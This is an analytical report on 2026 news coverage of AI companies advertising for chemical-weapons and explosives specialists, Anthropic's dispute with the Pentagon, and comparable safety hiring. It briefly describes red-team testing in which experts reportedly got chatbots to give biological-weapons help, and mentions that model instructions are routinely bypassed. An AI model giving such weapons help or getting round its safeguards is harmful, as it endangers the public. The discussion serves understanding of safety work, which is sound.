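The most common mistake was to write as if Anthropic had already filled the job. Besides the headlines about Anthropic "hiring" an expert, Somatirtha used the phrase "bring in" in a subheading, and Sim wrote of "the new appointment". Both articles make it fairly clear that Anthropic was still looking for someone. The mistake affects the framing a little, because a filled job suggests that someone is already dealing with the problem.

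A second error was to report that OpenAI had advertised for explosives experts. Semafor said in its first sentence that major AI firms were hiring "explosives experts", and Digital Watch said in its headline that both companies were recruiting "explosives specialists". OpenAI's advert for the biology and chemistry researcher asks for research engineers and doesn't mention explosives. Digital Watch's own text contradicts its headline, since the OpenAI jobs it describes are for researchers and a threat modeller. Both outlets seem to have assumed that OpenAI's job was the same as Anthropic's.

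Semafor also wrote that the person hired would help to train Claude. Training is not among the ten duties in Anthropic's advert, though engineers might well use the specialist's tests and rules when they train a model. The word "train" is imprecise and suggests an expert who teaches Claude about explosives. This matters because the main criticism in the BBC's report was the fear that the work would put more weapons knowledge into AI systems.

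Some company jargon also sounded military in the coverage. Anthropic's specialist would respond to "escalations", meaning flagged cases that need an urgent decision. Digital Watch changed this to "potential escalation signals", which in a publication for diplomats sounds like a warning of war. Cyber Daily quoted OpenAI's phrase "high-stakes launches" without explaining that OpenAI launches software. Most readers would work it out, but in an article about weapons the word could suggest missiles. Cyber Daily also made a safety job sound like a development job by writing that the OpenAI researcher would prepare the company's most capable models. The sentence it quoted from OpenAI was about preparing *for* such models.

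gentic.news made the most mistakes, though probably for the fewest readers. Besides crediting Anthropic with OpenAI's Preparedness team and framework, it guessed that the person hired would probably hold security clearances. Anthropic's advert mentions no clearance and offers to sponsor visas, which would be strange for a job that needed one, because American clearances are generally for citizens.

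The same article described the job as being about future models and a "potential long-term threat". This reassuring description doesn't fit the advert, because someone who reviews conversations and responds quickly to dangerous questions is working on a model that people already use. The advert shows that Anthropic thought some users might ask Claude to help make a chemical weapon, but it doesn't prove that Claude could.

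Some reports disagreed about how far Anthropic restricted military use of its AI. Somatirtha wrote that the company's restrictions "prevent military access to its AI systems", while the Jerusalem Post described several ways in which American security agencies were already using Claude. According to Cyber Daily, Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. Those objections are much narrower than a ban on military use, and they fit the Jerusalem Post's account better than Somatirtha's.

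Other errors would matter mainly to applicants or to people who check sources. GMX, the Jerusalem Post and B2B News, like Cyber Daily, presented the preferred years of experience as a minimum, which suggests that the BBC had done so first. The $600,000 figure in the Asia Business Daily is far above the top salary for any of the Anthropic or OpenAI jobs described earlier, so it presumably came from one of the other companies in the article. Mein-MMO credited research on the dangers of language models to "Cornell University" without naming an author or title. Cornell has long hosted a website where scientists from any institution can post their papers, so that may be the research's only connection with the university.

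The most damaging errors change how the job is framed. Somatirtha's account of the timing gives the job a cause it didn't have, and Financial News's headline gives it a different purpose. A wrong number of years, by contrast, leaves the reader with roughly the right idea of the job.

### The OECD's "AI hazard"

The OECD's database of AI incidents had classed the event as an "AI hazard" in an AI-written entry. The entry's explanation implies that the hazard is the possible misuse of the companies' models for weapons of mass destruction, and treats the recruitment only as a sign that people recognise the threat. It notes that no harm has occurred yet. But the entry's title is about companies that "hire weapons experts", so anyone who sees it next to the label will probably take the hiring to be the hazard.

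Even on the more generous reading, counting entries in the database could make a careful company look more dangerous than a careless one. If two companies release equally capable models and only one advertises for a chemist to test its model, only that company gets an entry.

The explanation also mentions autonomous weapons and "legal actions taken", which have nothing to do with the job descriptions. The system was probably summarising an article that had already combined the adverts with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. If so, it copied a journalist's frame into what looks like a neutral record of events. The OECD asks people not to report the database's contents as the official view of the OECD or its member countries, so it would be wrong to write that it considers the hiring a hazard.

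## Why did reports link the jobs to the Pentagon and the Iran war?

Most of the March reports gave Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon a sentence or two, enough to suggest a connection with the weapons job but not to explain the dispute. The dispute was over whether the contract terms would let the Department of War, as the US administration calls the Department of Defense, use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, neither of which concerned chemical weapons.

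### How the dispute began

The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In this ruling, issued in August, Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that both sides accepted. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

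The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on how the military could use Claude and to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could kill without a human decision, and on mass surveillance of Americans.

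Dario Amodei's reasons were that Claude was too unreliable for lethal decisions and that surveillance law was out of date. AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that legislators never considered, so he thought a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans much.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

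Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

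If Parnell was right, Anthropic's two exceptions would barely have restricted the military, and the argument was mostly about who could set limits. The Pentagon had one fairly concrete reason to care about that. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the department would have to call them "in real time" for permission to go beyond one of the limits. Having to make that call during an attack would be a real problem for an officer, even if it rarely happened.

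### The label, the lawsuits and OpenAI's agreement

On 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then applied the supply chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The military got six months to phase Claude out. The Iran war began on 28 February, so Claude was still in military systems when it started.

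Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to put ChatGPT into classified military systems, effectively replacing Claude. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had asked for much the same limits as Anthropic, on spying on Americans and on weapons that act without human control. The company later had to change the agreement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Amodei attacked OpenAI's behaviour in a note to Anthropic's staff, then apologised for it after it leaked.

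It is unclear why the Pentagon agreed so quickly with OpenAI, which wanted similar protections. OpenAI's terms may have been weaker than the ones Anthropic asked for, or the terms may have been close and the Pentagon objected partly to Anthropic itself. The second explanation is at least possible, because Michael had by then accused Amodei on X of having a "God-complex".

Hegseth's formal decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk is dated 3 March. One of the laws he used defines this as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. To justify the label, Michael wrote a four-page memo arguing, among other things, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The day after the decision, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon announced the label on 5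 March. Anthropic sued on 9 March, filing in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws.

Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no fair chance to respond. She struck down one label, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining an operation, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report in Defense News.

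The appeals court's fear makes more sense if it was about a model refusing requests than if it was about sabotage. Lin had found that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, which seems to leave little reason to fear sabotage. But the model can still refuse a request because of its training, without anyone at Anthropic doing anything.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. No later decision is known, so at the start of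 December 2026 one label had been struck down and the other was still in force.

### What is known about Claude's military use

Nobody disputes that the military used Claude. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes an April order in which the appeals court wrote that the Department of War had begun using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations". By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

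The best-known use was in the Maven Smart System, a military data platform run by Palantir, an American software company. Michael confirmed this indirectly in September, when he said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved to other companies' models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model".

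Accounts of what Claude did in Maven differ. The South Korean report *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), which drew on the BBC, described the work as sorting and analysing information. The Hans India's *Anthropic Seeks Weapons Policy Expert After Pentagon Rift Over AI Use* said that Maven, with Claude built in, reportedly helps select targets. Both may be true, because sorting intelligence reports is one step in choosing what to bomb. It isn't publicly known whether Claude only summarised reports or went as far as recommending targets.

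The evidence about Iran is weaker. On 5 March Amodei said he did not want to deprive troops of "important tools in the middle of major combat operations", which suggests they were using Claude. The outlets that connected the war with the adverts either relied on other outlets or gave no clear source. The military very likely used Claude during the war, but what it used Claude for is mostly unknown. Anthropic may not know either, since it can't see what the military types into its models.

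The phase-out also took longer than Hegseth had ordered. On 10 September, Michael estimated that it was about 90 per cent complete, and the Pentagon confirmed in early October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026) cited BBC sources, including former soldiers and contractors, who said Claude had still been in active use for data analysis the week before. The March reports that the military was using Claude were therefore correct, and that use continued for about six more months.

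### How three outlets joined the two stories

Silicon Canals made the most developed argument. It accepted that hiring experts to build guardrails looks responsible, then discussed the adverts alongside Anthropic's lawsuit and the use of Claude in Iran through Palantir. It argued that hiring a weapons expert supports the reputation for safety that Anthropic needs to attract staff and investors, while Palantir brings in the defence revenue it also needs.

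Silicon Canals added that none of this required hypocrisy, because each of Anthropic's positions makes sense separately and the incentives reward both. That is fair-minded, but it makes the theory very hard to test, because either choice fits it. If Anthropic works with the Pentagon, it is after revenue, and if it refuses, it is protecting its brand. The evidence on its motives is also mixed. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News, but O'Brien and Toropin reported that more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the week after the ban.

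Silicon Canals was also wrong to say that Anthropic "did not seek this arrangement" with the military. Anthropic deliberately supplied Claude Gov through partners, and it has advertised for a *Head of National Security Sales (DoW/IC)* to win business across the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. That post pays $550,000 to $700,000 including commission, more than double the salary for the weapons specialist. The advertisement is undated but can't be older than September 2025, when the department got its new name. The article would have had a stronger case if Silicon Canals had known about this job.

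Somatirtha tied the timing of the job to the lawsuit with little more than the word "follows".

The Hans India was more careful in saying plainly that the job was not weapons development. But it also wrote that the hiring came "months after" Anthropic "stepped away" from a Pentagon partnership. In fact, the advert was online before the break, and the government ended the partnership while Anthropic was still negotiating. A reader of that sentence would probably picture a company that had given up defence work on principle and then hired a chemist.

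### Coincidence or cause?

These articles mix three claims that need different evidence: that the events happened at the same time, that the dispute caused the hiring, and that a company can't credibly prevent weapons misuse while it serves a military. The dates help test the first two.

| Date | Adverts | Dispute |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | OpenAI is advertising for a chemical and biological research lead | |
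| Autumn 2025 | | Pentagon asks Anthropic to drop all restrictions |
| 9 January 2026 | | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" clauses |
| 13 January | First known listing of Anthropic's weapons job | |
| 27 February | | Trump's ban; OpenAI's agreement |
| 3–5 March | | Formal supply chain label |
| About 6 March | Second listing of the weapons job | |
| 9 March | | Anthropic sues |
| 17 March | BBC report | |

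The second listing appeared about a day after the Pentagon announced the label, and the BBC's report came eight days after the lawsuits. This timing is poor evidence of a connection, because Anthropic advertised the job for around fifteen weeks, from mid-January until at least the end of April, and the advert would have overlapped with almost anything that happened to the company that winter.

The advert came before the lawsuit but after the dispute began. By 13 January the dispute had been going on in private for months, and Hegseth had issued his order only four days earlier. So the dates alone don't rule out that Anthropic, under pressure over its restrictions, advertised for a weapons specialist to show that it took safety seriously.

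The duties make this unlikely. The specialist would test Claude's knowledge of chemicals and explosives and read suspicious conversations, and Anthropic can't read the military's conversations. Nothing in the job concerns autonomous weapons or surveillance. The sales job requires an active top-secret clearance, as one would expect of a post that deals with the Pentagon, and the weapons job mentions none. (Both adverts offer to sponsor visas, so that offer is standard text and says little about clearances.)

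OpenAI's hiring also counts against this theory, because the company was looking for a similar specialist in September 2025 and had no such quarrel with the Pentagon. Worry about what users might do with more capable models would explain the hiring at both companies, whereas the dispute could explain it only at Anthropic. Hardly anyone noticed Anthropic's advert for nine weeks, which also makes it less likely that the company meant it as a public gesture.

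The dispute probably had more to do with how reporters covered the job. Anthropic was in the news because of its dispute with the Pentagon, and a reporter could reasonably mention this as background. The vocabulary also made the two stories look more closely related than they were. Defense News described the dispute as a battle over "safety guardrails", and other outlets used "guardrails" for what the weapons specialist would build. The guardrails in the dispute were two contract clauses, while the specialist would build tests, filters and rules for a chatbot. "Weapons" was just as ambiguous, as the Financial News headline showed.

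### Can a company guard against weapons misuse and serve a military?

The third claim doesn't depend on dates. In its simplest form, it is that military work makes Anthropic's concern about weapons insincere. This is unconvincing because a wholesaler can supply morphine to hospitals and refuse to sell it to strangers without being a hypocrite, and the advert is about the equivalent of strangers, members of the public using Claude. A filter that catches a would-be poisoner on the public version works equally well whether or not an army also uses the model.

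A better argument starts from Anthropic having less control over military users than over ordinary ones. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave well, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and makes users accept a usage policy. The safeguards on the military version record risk scores for what people type, but they can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. The military's usage policy has fewer restrictions than the commercial one and is purely contractual, with no technical means for Anthropic to enforce it.

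So a large part of the weapons specialist's work does not extend to the military's network, where nobody at Anthropic could review a suspicious conversation or suspend the account.

Anthropic also adjusts Claude for customers it trusts. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. This was sensible, since a public health agency may have good reasons to ask questions that would look alarming from a stranger. But it means Claude's limits depend partly on who is asking, and Anthropic helps decide which customers qualify for an adjustment.

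A critic could argue that Anthropic's protections are strongest where the possible harm is smaller. It watches lone chatbot users closely but can't watch the state at all, and states have the laboratories, factories and aircraft needed to use weapons on a large scale, which lone users mostly lack. Anthropic insisted on only two restrictions in the negotiations, so it was apparently willing to give up any specific ban on weapons work in the military's terms. That would leave only the law and the military's good faith. The critic could add that the public has to trust Anthropic because it can't check what happens inside the military's systems, even though Anthropic can't check either.

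There is a good reply to much of this. The United States has joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons, so a clause allowing "all lawful uses" would not allow anyone to make them. Congress, the courts and the treaty's inspectors also have ways to hold a government to account that don't work on an anonymous user. The clause could cover explosives, which armies use lawfully every day, but the job is to prevent misuse, and Anthropic has not promised to keep Claude away from every weapon. Some of its protections also remain in the military version. Anthropic accepted the loss of a major customer to keep two of its limits, and although those limits had nothing to do with chemistry, this is better evidence that the company means what it says than a job advert could be.

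The reply refutes the claim that a company can't protect the public from weapons misuse while it sells to a military, but it doesn't support any broader promise. Anthropic can't vouch for what the military does with its models, even if the new specialist does the job perfectly. An outlet that wrote only that Anthropic wanted to stop its AI from being used for weapons therefore overstated what the company could deliver.

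The Pentagon and the critics had nearly opposite complaints. Michael's memo described Anthropic as having too much power over the military's AI, including the ability to change or disable it during a battle. The critics' argument is strongest if Anthropic has too little power. The evidence before Lin supports the critics on this point, because it shows that Anthropic hands over a finished model and has almost no control over it afterwards.

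If serving the military is inconsistent with guarding against weapons misuse, the same criticism applies to OpenAI. It was advertising for specialists in biological and chemical risks, and signed its agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic was banned. By September, Vincent reported, soldiers were using newer versions of ChatGPT in Maven, along with Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. Since the Pentagon dropped Claude in October, the criticism has applied more to OpenAI than to Anthropic. Silicon Canals mentioned OpenAI's advert but not its Pentagon agreement, while The Hans India did the reverse.

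## What did the companies say, and does their hiring record bear it out?

Neither company said much in public about the adverts. In March Anthropic gave the BBC one short answer and Mashable a slightly longer one. Euronews reportedly asked both companies for comment and got no immediate reply.

Anthropic told the BBC that the role resembled other jobs the company had already created, according to GMX. Anyone can check that claim against old job listings.

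Anthropic gave Mashable a little more detail. A spokesperson said that the company's usage policy forbids anyone to develop or design weapons with its products. The job, the spokesperson added, was on the Safeguards team, which works to prevent misuse of the company's models. The advert itself doesn't name a team. The usage policy is only a partial answer, because Anthropic needed the specialist precisely because some people will ignore a rule against making weapons. The rule also covered only ordinary customers, since the military had looser terms.

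None of this coverage contains a statement from OpenAI about its adverts. If OpenAI answered Konrad's questions in January, the answer is behind the newsletter's paywall.

OpenAI had largely explained its concerns the year before, however. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI executives expected upcoming models to reach the high-risk level of the company's preparedness framework, its system for measuring and limiting dangerous capabilities. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, expected some successors to the company's o3 model to reach that level. OpenAI was worried about "novice uplift", meaning that a model might help someone with little scientific training do what would otherwise take an expert. The company said it was increasing its safety testing in response.

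OpenAI posted its Research Lead job on 23 September 2025, about three months after the June warning. The Research Lead would run the guardrails against chemical and biological misuse, a job one would expect to follow from that warning. The warning was already public by March, and it explains the hiring better than anything either company is reported to have said that month.

By the end of the year OpenAI was also looking for a head of preparedness, at $555,000 plus equity. Sam Altman warned applicants that it would be "a stressful job", according to Fortune (2025). The harms Fortune listed from Altman's post concerned users' mental health and cybersecurity, so weapons were only one focus of the company's recruiting.

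### Had Anthropic created similar jobs before?

The clearest precedent is Anthropic's advert for a *Product Policy Manager, Bio, Chem, and Nuclear Risks*, which was online by July 2024, about 20 months before the BBC's report. The person hired would write rules to keep customers from using the models for biological, chemical or nuclear threats, and would review borderline cases. They would also work with outside researchers and the company's Frontier Red Team to decide which threats were most serious.

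The adverts differ mainly in how much the applicant already had to know. In the 2024 advert, Anthropic accepted expertise in any one of the three fields, listed "develop deep subject matter expertise" among the duties, and asked for no particular degree. By 2026 it wanted someone who had spent years on defence against chemical weapons or explosives, preferably with a PhD, and it offered $45,000 more at both ends of the salary range. The company seems to have divided a generalist's job into narrower ones as it grew.

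The 2024 job was mostly about writing rules, while Anthropic's *Technical Threat Investigator, Safeguards (CBRN)*, advertised online by September 2025, would catch people who break them. The investigator would search data on how people use Claude for signs that someone was trying to make a weapon, and might have to respond to urgent cases at weekends and on holidays. The advert covers explosives as well as CBRN threats, but focuses mainly on biological and chemical harm.

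Together, these two posts include most of what Anthropic wanted in March, so its hiring record supports its answer to the BBC. Only the emphasis on high-yield explosives and dirty bombs has no close precedent.

The answer is less reassuring than Anthropic may have intended. Stephanie Hare objected to the practice itself, whichever company was hiring, and the fact that such hiring is routine doesn't show whether it is wise. If Anthropic has been recruiting for this work since 2024, the practice is older than most of the BBC's readers would have guessed.

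### Google DeepMind's chemist

A Google DeepMind job advert is some of the best evidence that this hiring was routine. The BBC's report, as others retold it, did not mention the company. The advert, *Chemist (FTC - 12 Month Fixed Term Contract)*, was for someone with a PhD in synthetic organic chemistry to play the attacker and test whether a model would give usable help with chemical warfare agents. The chemist would brief the executives who decide whether to release a model. Applicants needed a thorough understanding of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. One copy of the advert was online by 7 March, ten days before the BBC's report.

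This job is at least as close to chemical weapons as Anthropic's, and much closer than the OpenAI job that most outlets described. But the March reports seem to have missed it, probably because the title "Chemist" didn't stand out. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic was also in the news for other reasons, but it suggests that the words "chemical weapons" and "explosives" were a large part of why Anthropic's advert became famous.

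Google DeepMind had been looking for such people for some time. Konrad mentioned its earlier search for a biosecurity scientist, but this is a looser match because the job, *Research Scientist, Biosecurity, Science*, was mainly about the misuse of specialised biology programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, rather than of chatbots.

By October 2025 Google DeepMind was advertising for an engineer to build CBRN tests and for a nuclear specialist. Google DeepMind's *Nuclear Engineer (2 year Fixed Term Contract)* compares the work to writing exams for students, except that the exams are for models. It also asks for someone who is curious about the impact of AI on biology. Presumably someone adapted the text from an advert for a biologist and left that line in, which is a fairly good sign that the company had advertised for this kind of specialist before.

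An advert alone doesn't prove that a company hired anyone. But according to the nuclear advert, the engineer would work closely with experts in chemistry, biology and nuclear physics, so the company had probably already hired some of them.

The OpenAI post most like Anthropic's is *Model Policy Manager, Chemical & Biological Risk* (2026). One job board dates it to 7 March, the same early date as the chemist's job. The team that advertised it also works on mental health and teenagers' safety.

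The table lists comparable posts that were online before the BBC's report. It leaves out the jobs that the report covered.

| Company | Job | Online by | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy manager for biological, chemical and nuclear risks | July 2024 | $200,000–$240,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Biosecurity scientist | January 2025 | Not given |
| Anthropic | CBRN threat investigator | September 2025 | $230,000–$355,000 |
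| OpenAI | Research lead for chemical and biological risk | September 2025 | $460,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Nuclear engineer | October 2025 | $197,000–$291,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Chemist | 7 March 2026 | $166,000–$244,000 |
| OpenAI | Policy manager for chemical and biological risk | 7 March 2026 | $207,000–$295,000 |

### Why the job titles were so blunt

Anthropic said more in July, when Axios reported on 32 of its safety openings. A spokesperson told Axios that the company "regularly" hires experts in sensitive fields to test its systems before it releases a model. The spokesperson said the job titles were so specific because Anthropic has to name the exact harm to recruit the right people. The company added that it employs hundreds of people dedicated to safety.

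The hiring record supports the word "regularly". The explanation of the titles is only partly convincing. Few explosives experts are likely to seek work at an AI company, and one who did would notice "High Yield Explosives" sooner than "Policy Manager". But Google DeepMind used the title "Chemist" for a job testing whether its models would help with chemical weapons. Anthropic's own 2024 title ended with "Risks", and the July title that Axios quoted refers to "Radiological & Nuclear Harms".

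The March job title doesn't include a word like "Risks", and it could almost describe someone in charge of a weapons stockpile. Adding the word would hardly have put off a qualified applicant, and it might have spared Anthropic some of the jokes about Skynet.

The July statement also doesn't match the July jobs well. The spokesperson talked about finding weaknesses before a model "ever goes live", but many of the openings were for enforcement analysts, whose work starts only once people are using the model. The spokesperson may have given Axios a general answer about safety hiring.

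### Anthropic turns to conventional weapons

On 21 August, Anthropic advertised for someone to run its policy on conventional weapons, at the same salary as the March post. Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026) covers all classes of these weapons, from firearms to autonomous systems that choose and attack targets without human approval. The dangers it mentions include a model writing guidance code or operating a weapon itself. Applicants can have worked for a weapons manufacturer, but they must be able to analyse weapons using only open sources.

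The August advert complicates what Anthropic told Mashable in March. The company already banned using Claude to develop weapons, but it was still looking for someone to work out where the ban applied. Anthropic acknowledges in the advert that a "crisp boundary" is difficult to define because the same capabilities serve civilian engineering. For example, software that keeps a delivery drone on course in a strong wind could do the same for an armed one, and an engineer who asks Claude for help with it might be working on either.

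The August job also overlaps with the Pentagon dispute, unlike the March one, because fully autonomous weapons were one of the two uses that Anthropic had refused to allow. An outlet would have had a much better case for linking this advert to the dispute. But the advert doesn't mention the dispute, and Anthropic could have wanted this specialist even if there had been no dispute.

Anthropic was also building a larger team. An undated job listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* is for an Anthropic manager to build and lead a group investigating CBRN weapons, explosives and "advanced weapons". The salary is $375,000 to $455,000. The top of that range happens to match the figure several outlets gave in March for OpenAI's job.

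By June, OpenAI was advertising for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* with at least eight years of technical CBRN experience. The specialist would run tests in which people try to get dangerous biological help from the models, and manage a bounty programme that pays outside researchers for finding ways to do so. The job pays $158,400 to $320,000, less than the researcher post that made the news, but it is much closer to what a reader would expect from a headline about OpenAI hiring weapons experts.

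### How the press told the later stories

Nine of the ten March articles compared earlier mentioned the Iran war or Anthropic's quarrel with the US government. In July, Axios and The Next Web didn't mention the war, and each gave the Pentagon only one sentence. Both focused more on who makes the rules. Axios ended by pointing out that companies were leading on guardrails because the government had no coherent system of regulation.

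The Next Web went further, writing that the firms building the most dangerous technology were also deciding how to contain it. It added that fewer than one in a hundred people with AI doctorates go to work for government. It also mentioned a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a watchdog modelled on those that oversee Wall Street.

Self-regulation by companies was a better subject than the war, because the jobs are an example of it and had little connection with Iran. Hare had made a similar point in March, though neither outlet quoted her or any other critic by name.

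The story became less accurate as other outlets retold it, as it had in March. The Cypriot outlet Politis ran the headline *Anthropic Hires 32 Experts to Stop Its Own AI From Causing Catastrophe*, which describes vacancies as hires. It also makes the AI sound responsible, although the jobs are about people who misuse it. TechNews in Taiwan mentioned only nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in its headline and covered the fraud and cybercrime jobs in the text. The OECD's international database of AI incidents gained another AI-written entry, *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), which noted that no harm had occurred.

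In October, Google DeepMind was looking for nuclear experts to test whether its models could help with fission, fusion and thermonuclear weapons. The pay was $174,000 to $252,000, with a 15 per cent bonus. Wilkins (2026) covered the advert in *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists* for the technology site Futurism, crediting the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, and called the listing "odd", even for an AI company.

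Both "odd" and "quietly" are hard to defend, since Google DeepMind had advertised a very similar job a year earlier and an online advert is public. Wilkins acknowledged that AI companies had been hiring academic experts for years, but compared many of them to "glorified fact-checkers" whose work goes into training new models. The nuclear expert would instead find out what a model could tell someone who wanted a bomb.

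The article's opening label, "Calling Dr. Freeman", seems to refer to the physicist hero of the video game *Half-Life*, in which a laboratory experiment lets in hostile aliens. Like the Skynet joke, it alludes to a fictional disaster.

Axios and The Next Web both reported that OpenAI was hiring a researcher on biological and chemical risks, the job that outlets had presented as news in March. Neither mentioned that similar adverts had made international news four months earlier. A reader who sees such a story every few months, each time presented as new, could easily conclude that the companies keep discovering new emergencies.

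That impression has some basis, because the hiring does appear to have grown. In 2024 Anthropic advertised for one person to cover three kinds of weapon. Two years later it had 32 safety openings at once, though some of those were about fraud. Google DeepMind was also still adding posts in July, when Effective Altruism listed openings there for virologists and for someone to lead its threat modelling on CBRN weapons and explosives. The growth could mean that the danger has increased, or that the companies have more users and more money, and the adverts alone don't show which.

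### Did anyone get the March job?

None of these reports names anyone who took Anthropic's post. One job board has archived Anthropic's January listing and no longer accepts applications for it, but another listed the post again on 28 April. OpenAI's researcher post had closed by late August.

A closed advert doesn't prove that a company hired someone, because the company may have given up or moved the duties to a job with a different title. Anthropic still wanted people with this knowledge in July, when it was looking for an analyst on chemicals and explosives, but it could have wanted one whether or not it had already found a policy manager.

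The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that the post is unfilled. Companies don't usually announce appointments at this level, and someone who knows how to make chemical weapons and can suspend the accounts of people who ask about them might prefer to stay anonymous.

### Hiring experts and stopping attackers

The adverts show that seeking weapons specialists has been normal at leading AI companies since at least 2024, but they are no evidence that the guardrails these specialists build are effective.

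Anthropic's August advert mentions two measures that would help to show it, recall and precision. Recall is the share of dangerous requests that a filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged requests that are dangerous. The imaginary filter described earlier had a recall of 90 per cent but a precision below 0.1 per cent. A company could employ 50 chemists and still have figures like these. None of the adverts or statements gives either figure for a real filter.

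Recall is especially hard to measure because a company can't count the dangerous requests that nobody noticed. A company can get around this by paying experts to pose as attackers, since it then knows how many attempts there were. According to OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), a database entry from April, security experts hired by AI companies for this kind of testing recorded several cases in which chatbots gave detailed help with biological weapons. The entry names ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini as chatbots that gave scientists such instructions.

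The entry is an AI-written summary of a news article, and it leaves open whether the instructions would have worked and whether the companies fixed the problem. If the summary is roughly right, the experts did what the companies pay them to do, which is some evidence that hiring them is worthwhile. The summary is also evidence against the guardrails, because the chatbots failed even though all three companies had been advertising for specialists in biological risks well before April.

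In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The number of such users it missed is unknown, perhaps even to Anthropic.

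## Which objections were raised, and do they hold?

Apart from the charge of inconsistency over military work, three objections to the hiring deserve an answer. Stephanie Hare raised two of them with the BBC: that the work may itself be unsafe, and that nobody outside the companies regulates it. The third, that tighter guardrails get in the way of honest chemists, hardly appeared in the March coverage, though it is probably the one Anthropic's customers are most likely to notice.

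### Does the work teach AI about weapons?

Sim quoted Hare asking whether it is "ever safe to use AI systems to handle sensitive chemicals and explosives information". B2B News presented this as a fear of leaks, and The Jerusalem Post as a risk that models would be exposed to more weapons data. The worry is reasonable, because people regularly find ways around instructions that tell a model not to reveal what it has learned. A company that gathers expert knowledge of weapons and puts it near a chatbot with millions of users might cause a leak it is trying to prevent.

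Whether a model learns from the experts depends on how the company uses their knowledge. Models learn during training, which adjusts billions of numbers inside them (their parameters) to fit a huge amount of text. Testing comes afterwards and doesn't change those numbers. If a chemist asks Claude a hundred questions about a nerve agent and marks the answers, the test doesn't add to the model's knowledge of nerve agents unless the company later includes the transcripts in its training data, which it can avoid. Semafor blurred the distinction between training and testing by using the word "train".

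A filter does have to learn what dangerous text looks like. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues trained one on text labelled harmful or harmless (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). To test it, they generated hazardous documents by putting hazardous questions to a version of Claude that would answer anything. So Hare is right that safety work can involve an AI system handling such material, and in this case writing it. But the finished filter only scores documents, so a member of the public can't ask it how to make a weapon.

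The main reply to the objection is that a chatbot gets most of its knowledge of weapons from ordinary training text, before a specialist tests it, so not hiring the specialist wouldn't remove that knowledge. A critic could answer that the company should remove the material before training, which several research groups have tried.

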